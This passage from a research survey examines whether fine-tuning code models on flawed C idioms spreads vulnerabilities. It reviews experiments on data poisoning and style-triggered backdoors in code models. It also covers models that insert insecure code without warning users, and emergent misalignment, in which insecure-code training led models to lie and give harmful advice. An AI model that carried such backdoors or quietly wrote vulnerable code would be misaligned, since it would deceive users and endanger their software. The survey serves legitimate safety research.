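*SecureCodeRL* (2026) shows how the last of these can fail. Its reward for Python programs gave 60% of the weight to tests and 40% to a static analyser. In a pilot evaluation the analyser flagged nothing, so every program received the same full marks for security, which cancel out of Rᵤ − Rₛ. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) instead uses a trained model to judge whether code is vulnerable, and notes that comprehensive unit tests are often too expensive to build for many different tasks. But if such a model is given only one function, it may lack the variable's declaration or the build settings that determine whether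 a check is safe.

Even a reward that separates the two forms corrects a rare flaw slowly. The factor q(1 − q) is 0.24 at q = 0.6 but only about 0.02 at q = 0.02. At that lower rate, if the model makes eight independent attempts at a task with one check, about 85% of tasks will produce no unsafe check to penalise. Timing leaks and secrets left in memory are even harder to correct, because the function returns the right answer for every input. The grader would have to inspect memory after the function returns, or compare execution traces for different keys, as Schneider and colleagues did.

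### Reasons the idiom might not take hold

Before fine-tuning, a model has probably already learned safe overflow checks, secure coding rules and arguments about why compilers delete unsafe checks. A short run on a small dataset may not change the code it writes much. If the dataset consists of old public code, the model may already know it, and *Breaking Memorization Barriers in LLM Code Fine-Tuning via Information Bottleneck* (2025) found that this can severely limit what fine-tuning teaches. In *Poison with Style* (2026), fine-tuning on vulnerable public code did not significantly raise the rates of some serious flaws.

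This objection is weaker for private code that the model has never seen. Safe examples in pretraining also haven't been enough to prevent integer flaws in generated code. *Broken by Default* (2026) reports a vulnerability rate of 87% for integer arithmetic in code written by seven models from 2024 and 2025, none of them deliberately trained on bad code. That figure covers integer flaws in general, not just checks that compilers delete.

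Security training could also counteract the idiom. Kalai and colleagues point out that training after pretraining reduces some copied errors, such as common misconceptions, and *Taught by the Flawed* (2025) found fewer security issues after training on Python code filtered by a static analyser. Li and colleagues found modest gains. One model's share of secure C programs rose from 56.0% to 58.8% after fine-tuning on whole repaired files, and to 62.4% when the training data contained only the blocks around each repair. The models were small by current standards. A static analyser scored the source code, so the result provides little evidence about flaws that appear during compilation. A company's own fine-tuning usually comes after the developer's security training and could undo part of it.

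The most serious objection is that current models can reason about undefined behaviour. Recent results make it hard to maintain, as the unsigned blog post *How GCC 4.3 deleted a NULL check in 2009* does, that models merely match patterns and don't understand the abstract machine that the C standard describes. *Everything in C is undefined behavior* (2026), by a programmer who has written C and C++ for about 30 years, reports that models asked to find undefined behaviour are right almost all the time. A model found many instances in OpenBSD, an operating system known for careful code. *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) combined a language model with the proof checker Lean to decide whether LLVM's rewrites of code were valid, with explicit rules for undefined behaviour. The system proved all 74 valid rewrites correct and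 refuted 73 of the 74 invalid ones.

In these cases, someone had asked the model to look for the problem. Models don't always apply the same knowledge during other tasks. When Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025) asked three leading models to translate a C function that returns `n + 1` into Python, none mentioned that the addition could overflow in C but not in Python. This is weak evidence of a failure, since the simple translation may be what most users want. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* (2026) gives a clearer example. In an ordinary review of C++ code, Claude Opus 4.8 missed undefined behaviour that a machine-checked proof exposed.

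Review can still reduce the risk considerably, especially as models can often recognise flaws in code they wrote. If a review caught 90% of unsafe checks, a rate of 2% would fall to 0.2%, and the chance of at least one unsafe check among 50 independent ones would fall from 64% to about 10%. A small model fine-tuned to spot vulnerable code would probably be a poor choice of reviewer. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, trained five such models on vulnerable C and C++ functions and their repaired versions. The models told the two apart with 52–58% accuracy, but about 56% of the functions in the dataset were vulnerable, so labelling everything vulnerable would have been about as accurate.

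## Experiments on reproducing flaws from fine-tuning data

No published experiment appears to have tested compiler-dependent idioms directly. The closest evidence comes from researchers who trained models on code with some other known defect and measured how often the models reproduced it. Most of these researchers wanted the models to reproduce the defect, because they were testing software or studying attacks, so their results are good evidence of what fine-tuning can do with well-chosen data but weaker evidence of what it does by accident.

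### Models trained on programs that exposed bugs

Deng, Zhang and colleagues ran the experiment closest in design in *Large Language Models are Edge-Case Fuzzers* (2023). They built FuzzGPT, a system for fuzzing, which means running software on many unusual inputs to make it fail. They tested PyTorch and TensorFlow, two libraries for building neural networks, and each input was a short Python program that called the library. Language models tend to write ordinary programs, which rarely expose new bugs, so the team collected code that had exposed bugs before. They took 1,750 snippets from PyTorch's bug reports and proposed code changes, and 633 from TensorFlow's. For each library, they fine-tuned a separate copy of CodeGen, an open model with 6 billion parameters, using the usual next-token loss.

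They also tried putting the old programs in a model's prompt instead of fine-tuning it. In one version, the prompt gave OpenAI's larger Codex model six complete examples. In another, it gave the model the beginning of one old program to finish. TitanFuzz, an earlier system, prompted models without using old bugs.

| Method | PyTorch: lines of the library run | PyTorch: valid programs | TensorFlow: lines of the library run | TensorFlow: valid programs |
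|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned CodeGen | 36,463 | 27.7% | 125,832 | 12.3% |
| Codex with six examples | 35,426 | 27.4% | 146,487 | 17.4% |
| Codex finishing an old program | 38,284 | 5.9% | 126,193 | 2.0% |
| TitanFuzz | 23,823 | – | 107,685 | – |

Fine-tuning did about as well as prompting with six examples on PyTorch and somewhat worse on TensorFlow, which had less training data. Because the base models differ, the results in the table don't separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of the model. All three versions of FuzzGPT made PyTorch crash in more distinct ways than TitanFuzz did. The best-known result, 76 bugs of which developers confirmed 49 as new, came from the version with six examples. The team did not run the full bug search with the fine-tuned models.

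Rerunning the old programs would have exposed only 2 of the 49 new bugs, so the new programs were not just copies. In one case, an example in the prompt crashed PixelShuffle, a PyTorch image function, by giving it an array with a dimension of size zero. Codex wrote a program that gave the function a similar array but also calculated a gradient (how the output changes with the input), and that calculation crashed. The change was small and came from prompting rather than fine-tuning, but a model that makes similar changes could carry an unsafe overflow check into new code.

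However, every training example included a description of a bug, and the team also asked for a bug when they used the model. The model may have learned to write strange code only when somebody asks for a bug, which would not affect what it writes for a programmer who asks for a file parser.

Old compiler bug reports can also help find new bugs. Liu and Legunsen (2025), in *Bug Histories as Sources of Compiler Fuzzing Mutators*, used language models to turn 1,760 bug reports for GCC and LLVM into 587 small code edits, then applied the edits to the compilers' own test programs. They found 65 bugs, and developers confirmed or fixed 60 of them. Two edits from GCC reports, one adding a function declaration and the other changing it to `static`, together crashed Clang by triggering a bug present since 2021.

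This weakens the earlier argument that knowing one compiler bug is unlikely to help a model find another. But the tool generated about 6.7 million programs in 24 hours, and the bugs it found were crashes. A compiler that crashes produces no program, so an attacker has nothing to exploit.

### Models that write programs compilers get wrong

Newer systems do trigger miscompilations. In *GapForge* (Zhu, Liang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o reads parts of a compiler's source code that existing test programs have not exercised, and describes a program that would reach them. StarCoder, a smaller code model, then writes the program. The system compiles it at `-O0`, `-O1`, `-O2` and `-O3` and compares the outputs, a form of differential testing. In 24 hours it wrote 14,571 programs for GCC 14.3.0 and 14,186 for LLVM 19.1.0. These exposed eight crashes and four miscompilations (one in GCC and three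 in LLVM).

One of the LLVM miscompilations involved nested range tests on an integer, combined with bit masking. Programmers write bounds checks using similar operations, so an error like this could plausibly affect a security check in real code.

The total is roughly one miscompilation per 7,200 programs, though the rate is higher if several programs triggered the same error. LegoFuzz, a rival system that also uses a language model, found 15 crashes and miscompilations in the same time. Csmith, a conventional random program generator, found none in 31,106 programs. Language models can evidently be good at triggering compiler errors when directed to do so. Neither model in GapForge was fine-tuned for the task, but the prompts specified compiler tests with nested conditions and loops, so the rate in everyday programming should be lower, and probably much lower.

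Comparing outputs across optimisation levels also catches programs with undefined behaviour. The same setup could therefore detect both kinds of compiler-dependent idiom, but someone would have to work out which kind each program contained.

### Deliberately poisoned code models

Research on attacks provides the clearest evidence that training can give a model a chosen flaw. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) separates data poisoning, where the attacker supplies only training data, from model poisoning, where the attacker also controls training and hands over the finished model. It also covers attacks without a trigger, in which the bad behaviour appears on ordinary inputs. Data poisoning without a trigger is very close to accidental learning. The main difference is how the examples got into the dataset, which does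 not affect the loss.

*Poison with Style* summarises the first attacks on code models, which date from 2021 to 2024. Schuster and colleagues (2021) made two early models recommend ECB, an encryption mode that reveals patterns in data because it encrypts identical blocks identically. The models recommended ECB whenever a programmer used an encryption library, which made the attack easy to notice. TrojanPuzzle (2024) hid the vulnerable code in documentation strings, the explanatory text inside a program. CodeBreaker (2024) used a language model to disguise vulnerable code so that static analysis tools would miss it.

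Models can learn some of these flaws from ordinary public code, without an attacker. *A Systematic Evaluation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods for the Security of Code* (2025) gives ECB mode as an example. When asked for an encryption function in Python, models produce code that uses ECB mode and hardcoded keys.

*Poison with Style* uses a trigger that the attacker never has to insert. Many Python programmers run an automatic formatter, which arranges line breaks and spacing in a recognisable way. The team trained models to write vulnerable code when the surrounding file followed the style of one formatter, Yapf, and secure code otherwise. They first fine-tuned each model on about 100,000 public scripts in five styles to teach it to tell the styles apart. They then fine-tuned it on between 13,638 and 32,706 examples of one weakness, depending on the weakness. A language model had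 written the code for these examples, and the team had sorted it with CodeQL, a static analysis tool. Half the examples paired the Yapf style with vulnerable code, and the other half paired its absence with secure code.

The main model was the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder. On new examples of the same kind, it failed to validate input properly in 94.9% of completions with the trigger and 3.2% without. For the other four weaknesses, the rate with the trigger ranged from 67.2% (SQL injection, where user input can alter a database query) to 94.1% (cross-site scripting, where an attacker's script runs in someone else's browser). The model also became moderately worse at ordinary programming. Before poisoning, it solved 85.4% of the tasks in HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems, while the poisoned versions solved between 73.8% and 82.9%.

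Telling the model to avoid the weakness made almost no difference. The team also fine-tuned a smaller poisoned model on 8,000 secure scripts. With the trigger present, its rate of flawed input validation stayed at about 98%, while its rate of SQL injection fell from 72.4% to 60.2%. Secure fine-tuning may work better on flaws learned by accident, because these secure scripts did not contain the trigger and so did not train the model to respond to it differently. If a model had learned an unsafe overflow check without any trigger, every safe check in later training would directly counter it.

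All of these experiments used Python, and CodeQL both selected the vulnerable examples and scored the results.

### Vulnerable code collected from public repositories

For accidental learning, the most informative experiment in *Poison with Style* is a preliminary one in Appendix D. Before writing their own examples, the team tried using real ones. They ran CodeQL on 6 million scripts from the Stack, a large collection of public code, and kept those with one of the five weaknesses. They removed the vulnerable function from each script and fine-tuned the model for one pass through the data to fill it back in. To test the model, they removed random functions from 1,000 secure scripts and asked it to complete them.

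The table compares this with the purpose-built data. The last two columns give rates with the trigger present, first on randomly chosen public scripts and then on ones chosen because they involve operations where the weakness can occur.

| Weakness | Original model | Trained on public vulnerable code | Purpose-built data, random scripts | Purpose-built data, relevant scripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
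| Improper input validation (CWE-20) | 3.4% | 38.2% | 46.8% | 90.9% |
| Path traversal, or reaching files outside the intended folder (CWE-22) | 3.5% | 14.2% | 29.8% | 64.8% |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | 0.5% | 2.3% | 83.2% | 95.2% |
| Operating system command injection (CWE-78) | 0.0% | too few examples | 30.8% | 80.9% |
| SQL injection (CWE-89) | 3.2% | no result | 1.0% | 35.3% |

Public code did worse than purpose-built data on all three weaknesses that had results, and the gap was very large for cross-site scripting. The comparison is rough because the two tests can't have been equally demanding. In the main experiment, the original model's rates on random scripts were 0.3% or less, well below most of the rates in the table's first column.

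The team concluded that public code is an inefficient way to poison a model, partly because vulnerable examples are scarce and partly because they do such different things. This conclusion is reasonable for an attacker, who wants the flaw to appear reliably. It also somewhat supports the objection that fine-tuning on old public code might change little.

But the same numbers look worse for a company that fine-tunes a model and doesn't want the flaw at all. After a single pass through code that real programmers had written, the rate rose about elevenfold for input validation, fourfold for path traversal and nearly fivefold for cross-site scripting. The table also probably understates how often the model produced the vulnerable version when the flaw was possible, because many of the randomly removed functions gave no opportunity for it. For example, a function that never uses a file name cannot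 contain a path traversal.

Another unusual feature of the training set makes the result less worrying. The code was natural, but it was selected so that every function the model learned to fill in was vulnerable. A company's own code would mix safe and unsafe functions, so if the model matched the frequencies in the data, the increase would be smaller.

It is unclear whether the two explanations for the weak results would apply to compiler-dependent idioms. The surrounding programs would be just as varied, but the overflow check itself is a single short line that looks much the same everywhere. A cross-site scripting flaw can depend on several steps in different parts of a program. Examples may not be scarce either, judging by the Debian survey. An overflow check seems easier to learn from public code than most of the flaws in the table, but this is a guess.

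### Flaws learned from user ratings

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a user could teach a model to give insecure answers through thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone. The simulated attacker chose prompts that led the model to give secure or insecure answers roughly at random, then approved the insecure ones. It could not write the answers itself.

The insecure pattern was `verify=False`, an option in a popular Python library that turns off the check of a website's identity and lets an attacker on the network intercept the traffic. Of the 2,000 training examples, 200 were poisoned and the rest were ordinary ratings. After training, Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters, used the insecure pattern in 60% of open-ended programming answers. When it had to choose between a secure and an insecure version, it chose the insecure one 53% of the time.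 The paper gives no starting rate for either figure, so the size of the change is unknown, and 53% is close to chance.

The team also used ratings to teach the model about an imaginary animal. With datasets of up to 5,000 examples, the model picked the false claim in multiple-choice questions but didn't repeat it in open-ended answers. Even when 5,000 of 10,000 examples were poisoned, it repeated the claim in open-ended answers only 16% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening something a model already does is easier than teaching it something new. Teaching a model to write an unsafe overflow check is one of the easier cases, because any model trained on public C code has seen both the safe and unsafe forms. Teaching it to trigger an obscure compiler bug is more like teaching it about the imaginary animal.

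The study also tested dilution, using false financial news. Training on 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones raised the rate at which the model picked the false headline from 34% to 73%. The number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share. *Poison with Style* found nearly the opposite when it combined its two training stages into one. With the poisoned examples mixed into the 100,000 ordinary scripts, the model behaved almost exactly as it had before training.

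One possible explanation is that the ordinary data played different roles. Ratings of unrelated answers have no bearing on a headline about the stock market. But about a fifth of the 100,000 scripts were in the Yapf style, and they gave the model examples of such files completed normally, which contradicted the trigger. If that is right, a few hundred unsafe overflow checks could influence a model even in a very large dataset, as long as it contained few safe ones. This agrees with the loss argument, in which only the mix of safe and unsafe checks matters.

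Ordinary users would steer a model toward unsafe checks less strongly than this attacker, because they overlook such checks rather than consistently preferring them. If they approve safe and unsafe checks equally often, their ratings won't steer it toward either.

### Fine-tuning on secure code

If training on flawed code makes flaws more common, training on secure code should make them rarer. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (Soltanian Fard Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) tested this on five models, including GPT-5 and a version of DeepSeek-R1. The models completed ten security-sensitive programs in Python, Java, JavaScript and Go, and CodeQL checked the results. Fine-tuning on secure examples left about 80% fewer weaknesses, on average, than the best of three prompting strategies. Both fine-tuning and the prompting strategies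 eliminated SQL injection.

However, the fixes sometimes created new weaknesses, often in the code the model had added to validate input. This is a concern for C because unsafe overflow checks occur in validation code. A model trained to check its inputs more often might write more checks that compilers delete. The study did not include C, so whether this happens is unknown.

The fine-tuning study by Li and colleagues did use C and C++, and the gains were much smaller. The improvement of about six percentage points in C described earlier was the best result for one of the two models. The other model, CodeLlama, improved at best from 60.4% to 60.7% secure programs, and some versions of the training data made it worse.

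These percentages also exclude programs that did not compile. After CodeLlama was trained on repaired functions, the share of its compiled C++ programs that were secure rose from 59.7% to 65.1%, but the share that compiled at all fell from 82.4% to 67.6%. Out of 780 attempts, it produced 343 programs that compiled and passed the security check, compared with 384 before training. A developer who discards code that doesn't compile would get a higher share of secure programs, but fewer usable ones.

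More training data did not reliably make the generated code more secure. In a smaller test with 90 attempts per setting, Li and colleagues increased the training data from 100 vulnerability fixes to 507. The share of secure code rose from 62.5% to 79.2% in C and fell from 81.2% to 62.5% in C++. Because the two languages are so similar, such large changes in opposite directions suggest that much of the variation is noise.

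The contrast with the poisoning results seems to be due more to the quality and focus of the data than to whether the models were learning good or bad habits. The poisoning team had tens of thousands of examples of a single weakness, all written for the purpose, while Li and colleagues used real repairs of many different weaknesses, in files that consisted mostly of unrelated code. The poisoning team's results were also much weaker when it used real code. The experiments therefore don't establish that models learn bad habits more easily than good ones.

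### What carries over to compiler-dependent idioms

Fine-tuning can change how often a model chooses a flawed form over a safe one it also knows, even in programs unlike those it was trained on. Experiments found this effect with next-token training and with training on ratings, and for several unrelated flaws. Of their findings, this is the most likely to apply to compiler-dependent vulnerabilities, because an overflow check can also be written in a flawed or a safe form.

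The size of the effect can't be assumed to be the same for compiler-dependent flaws. Even within one study using public code, the final rate ranged from 2.3% to 38.2%. The rate before fine-tuning is probably different too. *Poison with Style* found that the original models rarely wrote the flaws being tested, and attributes this to safety training. Developers may have put less effort into preventing integer overflow, and *Broken by Default* found integer flaws to be very common in code from unpoisoned models. Fine-tuning might then have less room to raise the rate, but safety training might also resist it less.

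The largest gap is in measurement. These studies of insecure code scored the source with a static analyser or a language model as judge, which works for `verify=False` because it turns off the same protection on every machine. But the safety of `if (x + 10 < x)` depends on the type of `x` and on the compiler, so scoring the source does not work there.

Researchers could test overflow checks directly by fine-tuning a model on each of three versions of the same C dataset: one with safe checks, one with unsafe checks on signed variables, and one with the same checks on unsigned variables, where they are correct. The third version would show whether a model had learned when such a check is safe or only what it looks like. Researchers would then ask each model for ordinary programs, compile them with several compilers at `-O0` and `-O2`, and run them with values near the overflow limit. If one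 model wrote vulnerable checks in 2% of programs and another in 4%, testing about 1,140 programs from each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

Detecting an increase in miscompilations would require far more programs. If fine-tuning doubled the rate from GapForge's one program in 7,200 to two in 7,200, the same calculation gives about 170,000 programs per model, or roughly 12 days at GapForge's speed. Ordinary programs probably trigger miscompilations much less often than programs designed to do so, and the number of programs required is inversely proportional to the rate.

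## Experiments on effects beyond the trained pattern

Training a model on one narrow kind of bad answer can also change how it behaves on subjects that the training data never mentions. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) discovered this in *Emergent Misalignment*, when they fine-tuned models to write insecure code and some of them began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. A company that fine-tunes a model on code with unsafe overflow checks might therefore see problems other than the unsafe checks it would expect.

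### Insecure code and unrelated questions

The dataset contained 6,000 requests for help with Python programs. The assistant answered each one with vulnerable code, without being asked to and without warning the user. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, reports that GPT-4o praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice after training on this data. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model built for programming.

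The misalignment rate depends heavily on which questions are asked. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions chosen afterwards because they had produced interesting behaviour. The rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance, as Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. The 6% rate better indicates how far the behaviour spread.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models, comparing each with a copy trained on secure code. The result held for GPT-4o, but only two of the open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, showed the effect in both training runs. Three more showed it in one. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), Li, Dai and colleagues found harmful answers in four smaller models, with 27 to 32 billion parameters, after training on the same insecure code. They scored the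 answers directly rather than subtracting the effect of training on secure code, so the two studies are hard to compare. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) cites earlier work on two families of open models, in which only the versions specialised for programming showed the effect.

The most useful finding for software security is that a model can learn to write insecure code almost completely while its answers to general questions still look fine. Schreiber and Goldstein tested copies of each model saved during training. In the seven runs that ended in broad misalignment, the models had learned an average of 93% of the insecure coding task by the last copy that still behaved normally elsewhere. The researchers recommend stopping at that point, which makes sense if the goal is to learn the task without the side effect. But because the task here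 is writing insecure code, stopping there would still leave a model with the security flaw.

### What the teaching control implies

Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code, and the other kept the insecure answers but changed the requests so that the user explicitly asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. Neither dataset produced broad misalignment on the standard questions.

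Because the insecure answers were identical, the code alone can't explain the effect. Betley and colleagues suggested that the effect depends on the assistant's apparent intent. Slipping a vulnerability into an ordinary program seems malicious, whereas supplying a requested teaching example is helpful.

The request matters because it affects how strongly vulnerable code indicates malice. If an honest assistant would answer 10% of ordinary requests with vulnerable code and a malicious one 90%, each vulnerable answer multiplies the odds that the assistant is malicious by nine. If the user asked for vulnerable code, both assistants would supply it equally often, and the odds would stay the same. Training favours changes that make the examples easier to predict, although it does not compute these odds. When the request already explains the vulnerable code, making the model more malicious would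 not improve the prediction.

Later tests found some misalignment in the control too. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the teaching data, then asked it general questions in similar wording. They added that the user was preparing class materials and that the answer would not intentionally contain errors. With this wording, misaligned answers rose from near zero to 7.1%, while models trained on secure code stayed near zero. GPT-4o reached only 0.3%. A legitimate reason can therefore prevent the broad effect in one model, and in another partly confine it to prompts that resemble the training data.

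A flaw in the training data doesn't need to be blatant to cause broad misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on wrong advice about subjects such as health and car maintenance. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. The difference may partly be an artefact, because models trained on the obvious errors gave more absurd answers, which the grading rules counted as incoherent instead of misaligned.

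### Misbehaviour that depends on the prompt

Dubiński and colleagues mainly tested ways to remove emergent misalignment. They found that several methods left what they call conditional misalignment, in which the model behaves well on standard questions but misbehaves when the prompt resembles the original training data. Nobody designed these cues, unlike the triggers in poisoning attacks.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on the insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. They tested it on the eight original questions, which had nothing to do with code, both as ordinary questions and with an instruction to fill in a template and format the answer as a Python string. After 10,000 benign examples, the model gave misaligned answers to 0.1% or fewer of the ordinary questions and 0.41% of those with the coding instruction. GPT-4o without this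 fine-tuning gave no misaligned answers with that instruction.

The difference is real but small. A rate of 0.41% is about ten answers out of 2,400, from eight questions answered 100 times each in three training runs. In the checkpoint that the team examined most closely, such answers came mostly from two questions. The benign training had removed nearly all the misbehaviour, even in the coding format.

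Mixing the two kinds of data in a single training run worked much less well:

| Training data | Wording of the test questions | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code only (Betley and colleagues) | Ordinary | 20% | – |
| Insecure code only (Betley and colleagues) | Resembling code | 65% | – |
| 90% insecure code, 10% benign chat | Ordinary | below 0.4% | below 2.1% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% benign chat | Python string | 25.0% | 43.3% |
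| 20% insecure code, 80% benign chat | Ordinary | below 0.4% | below 2.1% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% benign chat | Python string | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 benign chats | Ordinary | 0.1% or less | near 0% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 benign chats | Python string | 0.41% | – |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | Ordinary | near 0% | near 0% |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | Teaching request | 0.3% | 7.1% |

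GPT-4o showed almost no misalignment on ordinary questions, even when benign chat made up only 10% of the fine-tuning data. Cutting the insecure code from 90% to 20% of the mix barely changed the rate of misaligned answers in the coding format. This is probably because chat and code are easy to tell apart, so a model can learn a separate behavior for each, as in the earlier example of old drivers and newer code.

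The cue can also be a topic rather than a format. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. When a user was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip.

All of these tests measured harmful answers to general questions, so they do not show whether the models still wrote insecure code after the benign training. The models may well have done so, because the benign examples were conversations and few of them would have contradicted a coding habit. To check a fine-tuned model for compiler-dependent idioms, a company would need to give it realistic C tasks, preferably in the style of its training data.

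### Explanations for the spread

The best causal evidence supports an explanation based on personas, the kinds of character that a model can imitate. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning on bad advice, and artificially raised or lowered each one. Ten had a strong effect on misalignment. Raising the most influential, which the team calls a "toxic persona", made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and lowering it suppressed misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models. The experiment shows that the feature can control the behaviour, but provides less evidence about why insecure code should activate it.

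Soligo and colleagues (2026) suggest that models may become generally harmful because this is an easier way to fit the data than becoming harmful in one subject only. According to the summary in *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026), the broad solution is more stable and reaches a lower loss. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid the broad solution by varying the learning-rate schedule while training a model on risky financial advice. None of the schedules gave clearly better behaviour at the same or lower training loss. This seems at odds with Schreiber and Goldstein's recommendation to stop training early, but the training data may account for the difference. Schreiber and Goldstein found the task and the side effect harder to separate when the training subject was closer to the misbehaviour, and bad financial advice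 is closer to general harmfulness than insecure Python is.

Another explanation is that fine-tuning makes a model forget its earlier safety training. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) supports this by noting that benign data can also cause some misalignment, though much less. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that both the most upvoted and the most downvoted human-written answers to chemistry questions caused some broad misalignment, though the downvoted ones caused more. But forgetting can't be the whole explanation, because Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues saw about as much misalignment in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training.

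Li, Dai and colleagues argue that the effect spreads to prompts similar to the training data, rather than through a general evil persona. They measured how close each test prompt was to the training prompts inside the model before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, closer prompts drew more harmful answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5%. When the team instead told the original models to act evil, the average correlation with distance fell to nearly zero.

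The correlation is weaker evidence than its size suggests. The team averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best-performing layer of each model, both of which tend to raise the correlation. When the team told four models to act evil, the correlation in one of them was −0.66, about the same as after fine-tuning. The change of format is stronger evidence because it altered the training data directly. It also fits the results on conditional misalignment, in which the same model behaved differently depending on whether the question resembled code. A persona that appears only in certain contexts would fit both sets of findings.

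### Transfer between languages and weaknesses

For compiler-dependent vulnerabilities, other flaws in code matter more than harmful answers about politics or medicine. A model trained on unsafe overflow checks might also start to leave out bounds checks, or a model trained on insecure Python might write worse C. No published experiment appears to have tested whether training on insecure code has either effect, though there is some evidence from training on secure code.

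In *SecPI*, Wang, Mündler and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four reasoning models on 1,327 Python problems, each with a worked solution that listed the weaknesses that might apply and explained how to avoid them. On tasks in C, C++, JavaScript and Go, the share of programs that were both correct and secure rose by 4.5 to 14.0 percentage points. The benchmark tests security by running the programs and attacking them, which gives better evidence than a static analyser's score.

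The team also trained one model only on injection flaws, such as SQL injection, and tested it on memory safety, then did the reverse. Security improved in both cases. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the paper's table contains figures that can't both be right. It lists the share of all programs that are both correct and secure as higher than the share of correct programs that are secure, which is impossible.

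This transfer may not extend to insecure habits. The models learned a procedure, thinking through possible weaknesses before writing code, which is useful in any language. An overflow check, by contrast, is a particular piece of syntax, and copying an unsafe one from C would cause problems in C++ but not in Java.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) obtained less consistent results with C and C++ in *Learn from Your Mistakes*. They trained three small models on repaired functions covering 110 types of weakness and tested them on 40 other types. After ordinary fine-tuning, the number of vulnerabilities fell from 64 to 50 for CodeLlama-7B, but rose from 30 to 58 for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and from 37 to 56 for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B. A method that also trained the models to avoid their own insecure alternatives reduced the number for all three.

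Surprisingly, repaired code made two models worse, possibly because they began to write more complete programs, which gave them more room for mistakes. The larger Qwen model's HumanEval score rose from 51.6% to 73.3% at the same time. A language model judged the security of the C and C++ code, so some of the change may also come from the judge. Chen and colleagues also report transfer from C and C++ to four other languages, but their CodeLlama counts for that test are identical to those for C and C++, so that result is hard to rely on.

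Training on text that contains no code can also affect security. *SoK* (2025), a study of security problems in AI programming tools, describes fine-tuning Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5-Coder on online comments. Toxic comments increased vulnerabilities in the models' code by 34% relative to the starting rate, more than twice the effect of benign comments, while the code worked as well as before. This reverses the original experiment and suggests a link between a model's general disposition and the security of its code. If so, training on openly malicious code could increase other vulnerabilities by changing that disposition. Whether unsafe overflow checks would have the same effect depends on whether the model associates them with malicious code.

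### Whether compiler-dependent idioms would have the broad effect

Fine-tuning on compiler-dependent vulnerabilities, at least as they occur in ordinary code, probably would not affect a model's behavior beyond the trained pattern. This is an inference that nobody seems to have tested. In the insecure Python data, the assistant gave users something worse than they had asked for. By contrast, an overflow check that a compiler deletes looks like an attempt to protect the user, as does a `memset` meant to erase a key. A programmer who doesn't know the compiler's rules could write either one with good intentions.

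A version of the earlier calculation applies here. Suppose such a programmer writes the unsafe form of the check 60% of the time, and a saboteur 90%. Each unsafe check then multiplies the odds of sabotage by 1.5, and each safe one by 0.25. If three out of every five checks are unsafe, each group of five cuts the odds to about a fifth of what they were. If all five are unsafe, the odds rise more than sevenfold. Old code that mixes the two forms would therefore look like an honest programmer's work, while a dataset filtered to contain only unsafe checks might not.

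The model's ability to recognise undefined behaviour before fine-tuning could also matter. A weak model may learn the unsafe check as a normal safety check, while a model that recognises undefined behaviour might learn that the assistant knowingly keeps giving users protection that will fail. That is closer to the subtly wrong advice that did cause misalignment. More capable models could therefore be more prone to broad misalignment from the same training data.

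The experiment proposed earlier, which compares safe checks, unsafe checks on signed variables, and the same checks on unsigned variables, could test this if researchers added two datasets. One would contain openly insecure C, such as programs that omit a requested bounds check. The other would pair the unsafe signed checks with prompts that request examples of code that compilers delete. Researchers would ask every model the general questions, both plainly and inside a C template, and test the C programs it writes for unrelated weaknesses. They should include some base models that can explain the flaw when asked and some that can't.

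If broad misalignment depends on apparent intent, the openly insecure data should cause it and the unsafe checks should cause little or none, except perhaps in models that understand the flaw. By the same calculation as before, detecting a rise in misaligned answers from 0.1% to 1% would take about 1,060 answers per condition. Those answers should come from several training runs, because Schreiber and Goldstein found that some models showed the effect in one run but not in another.

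## Measurements of the C and C++ code that models write

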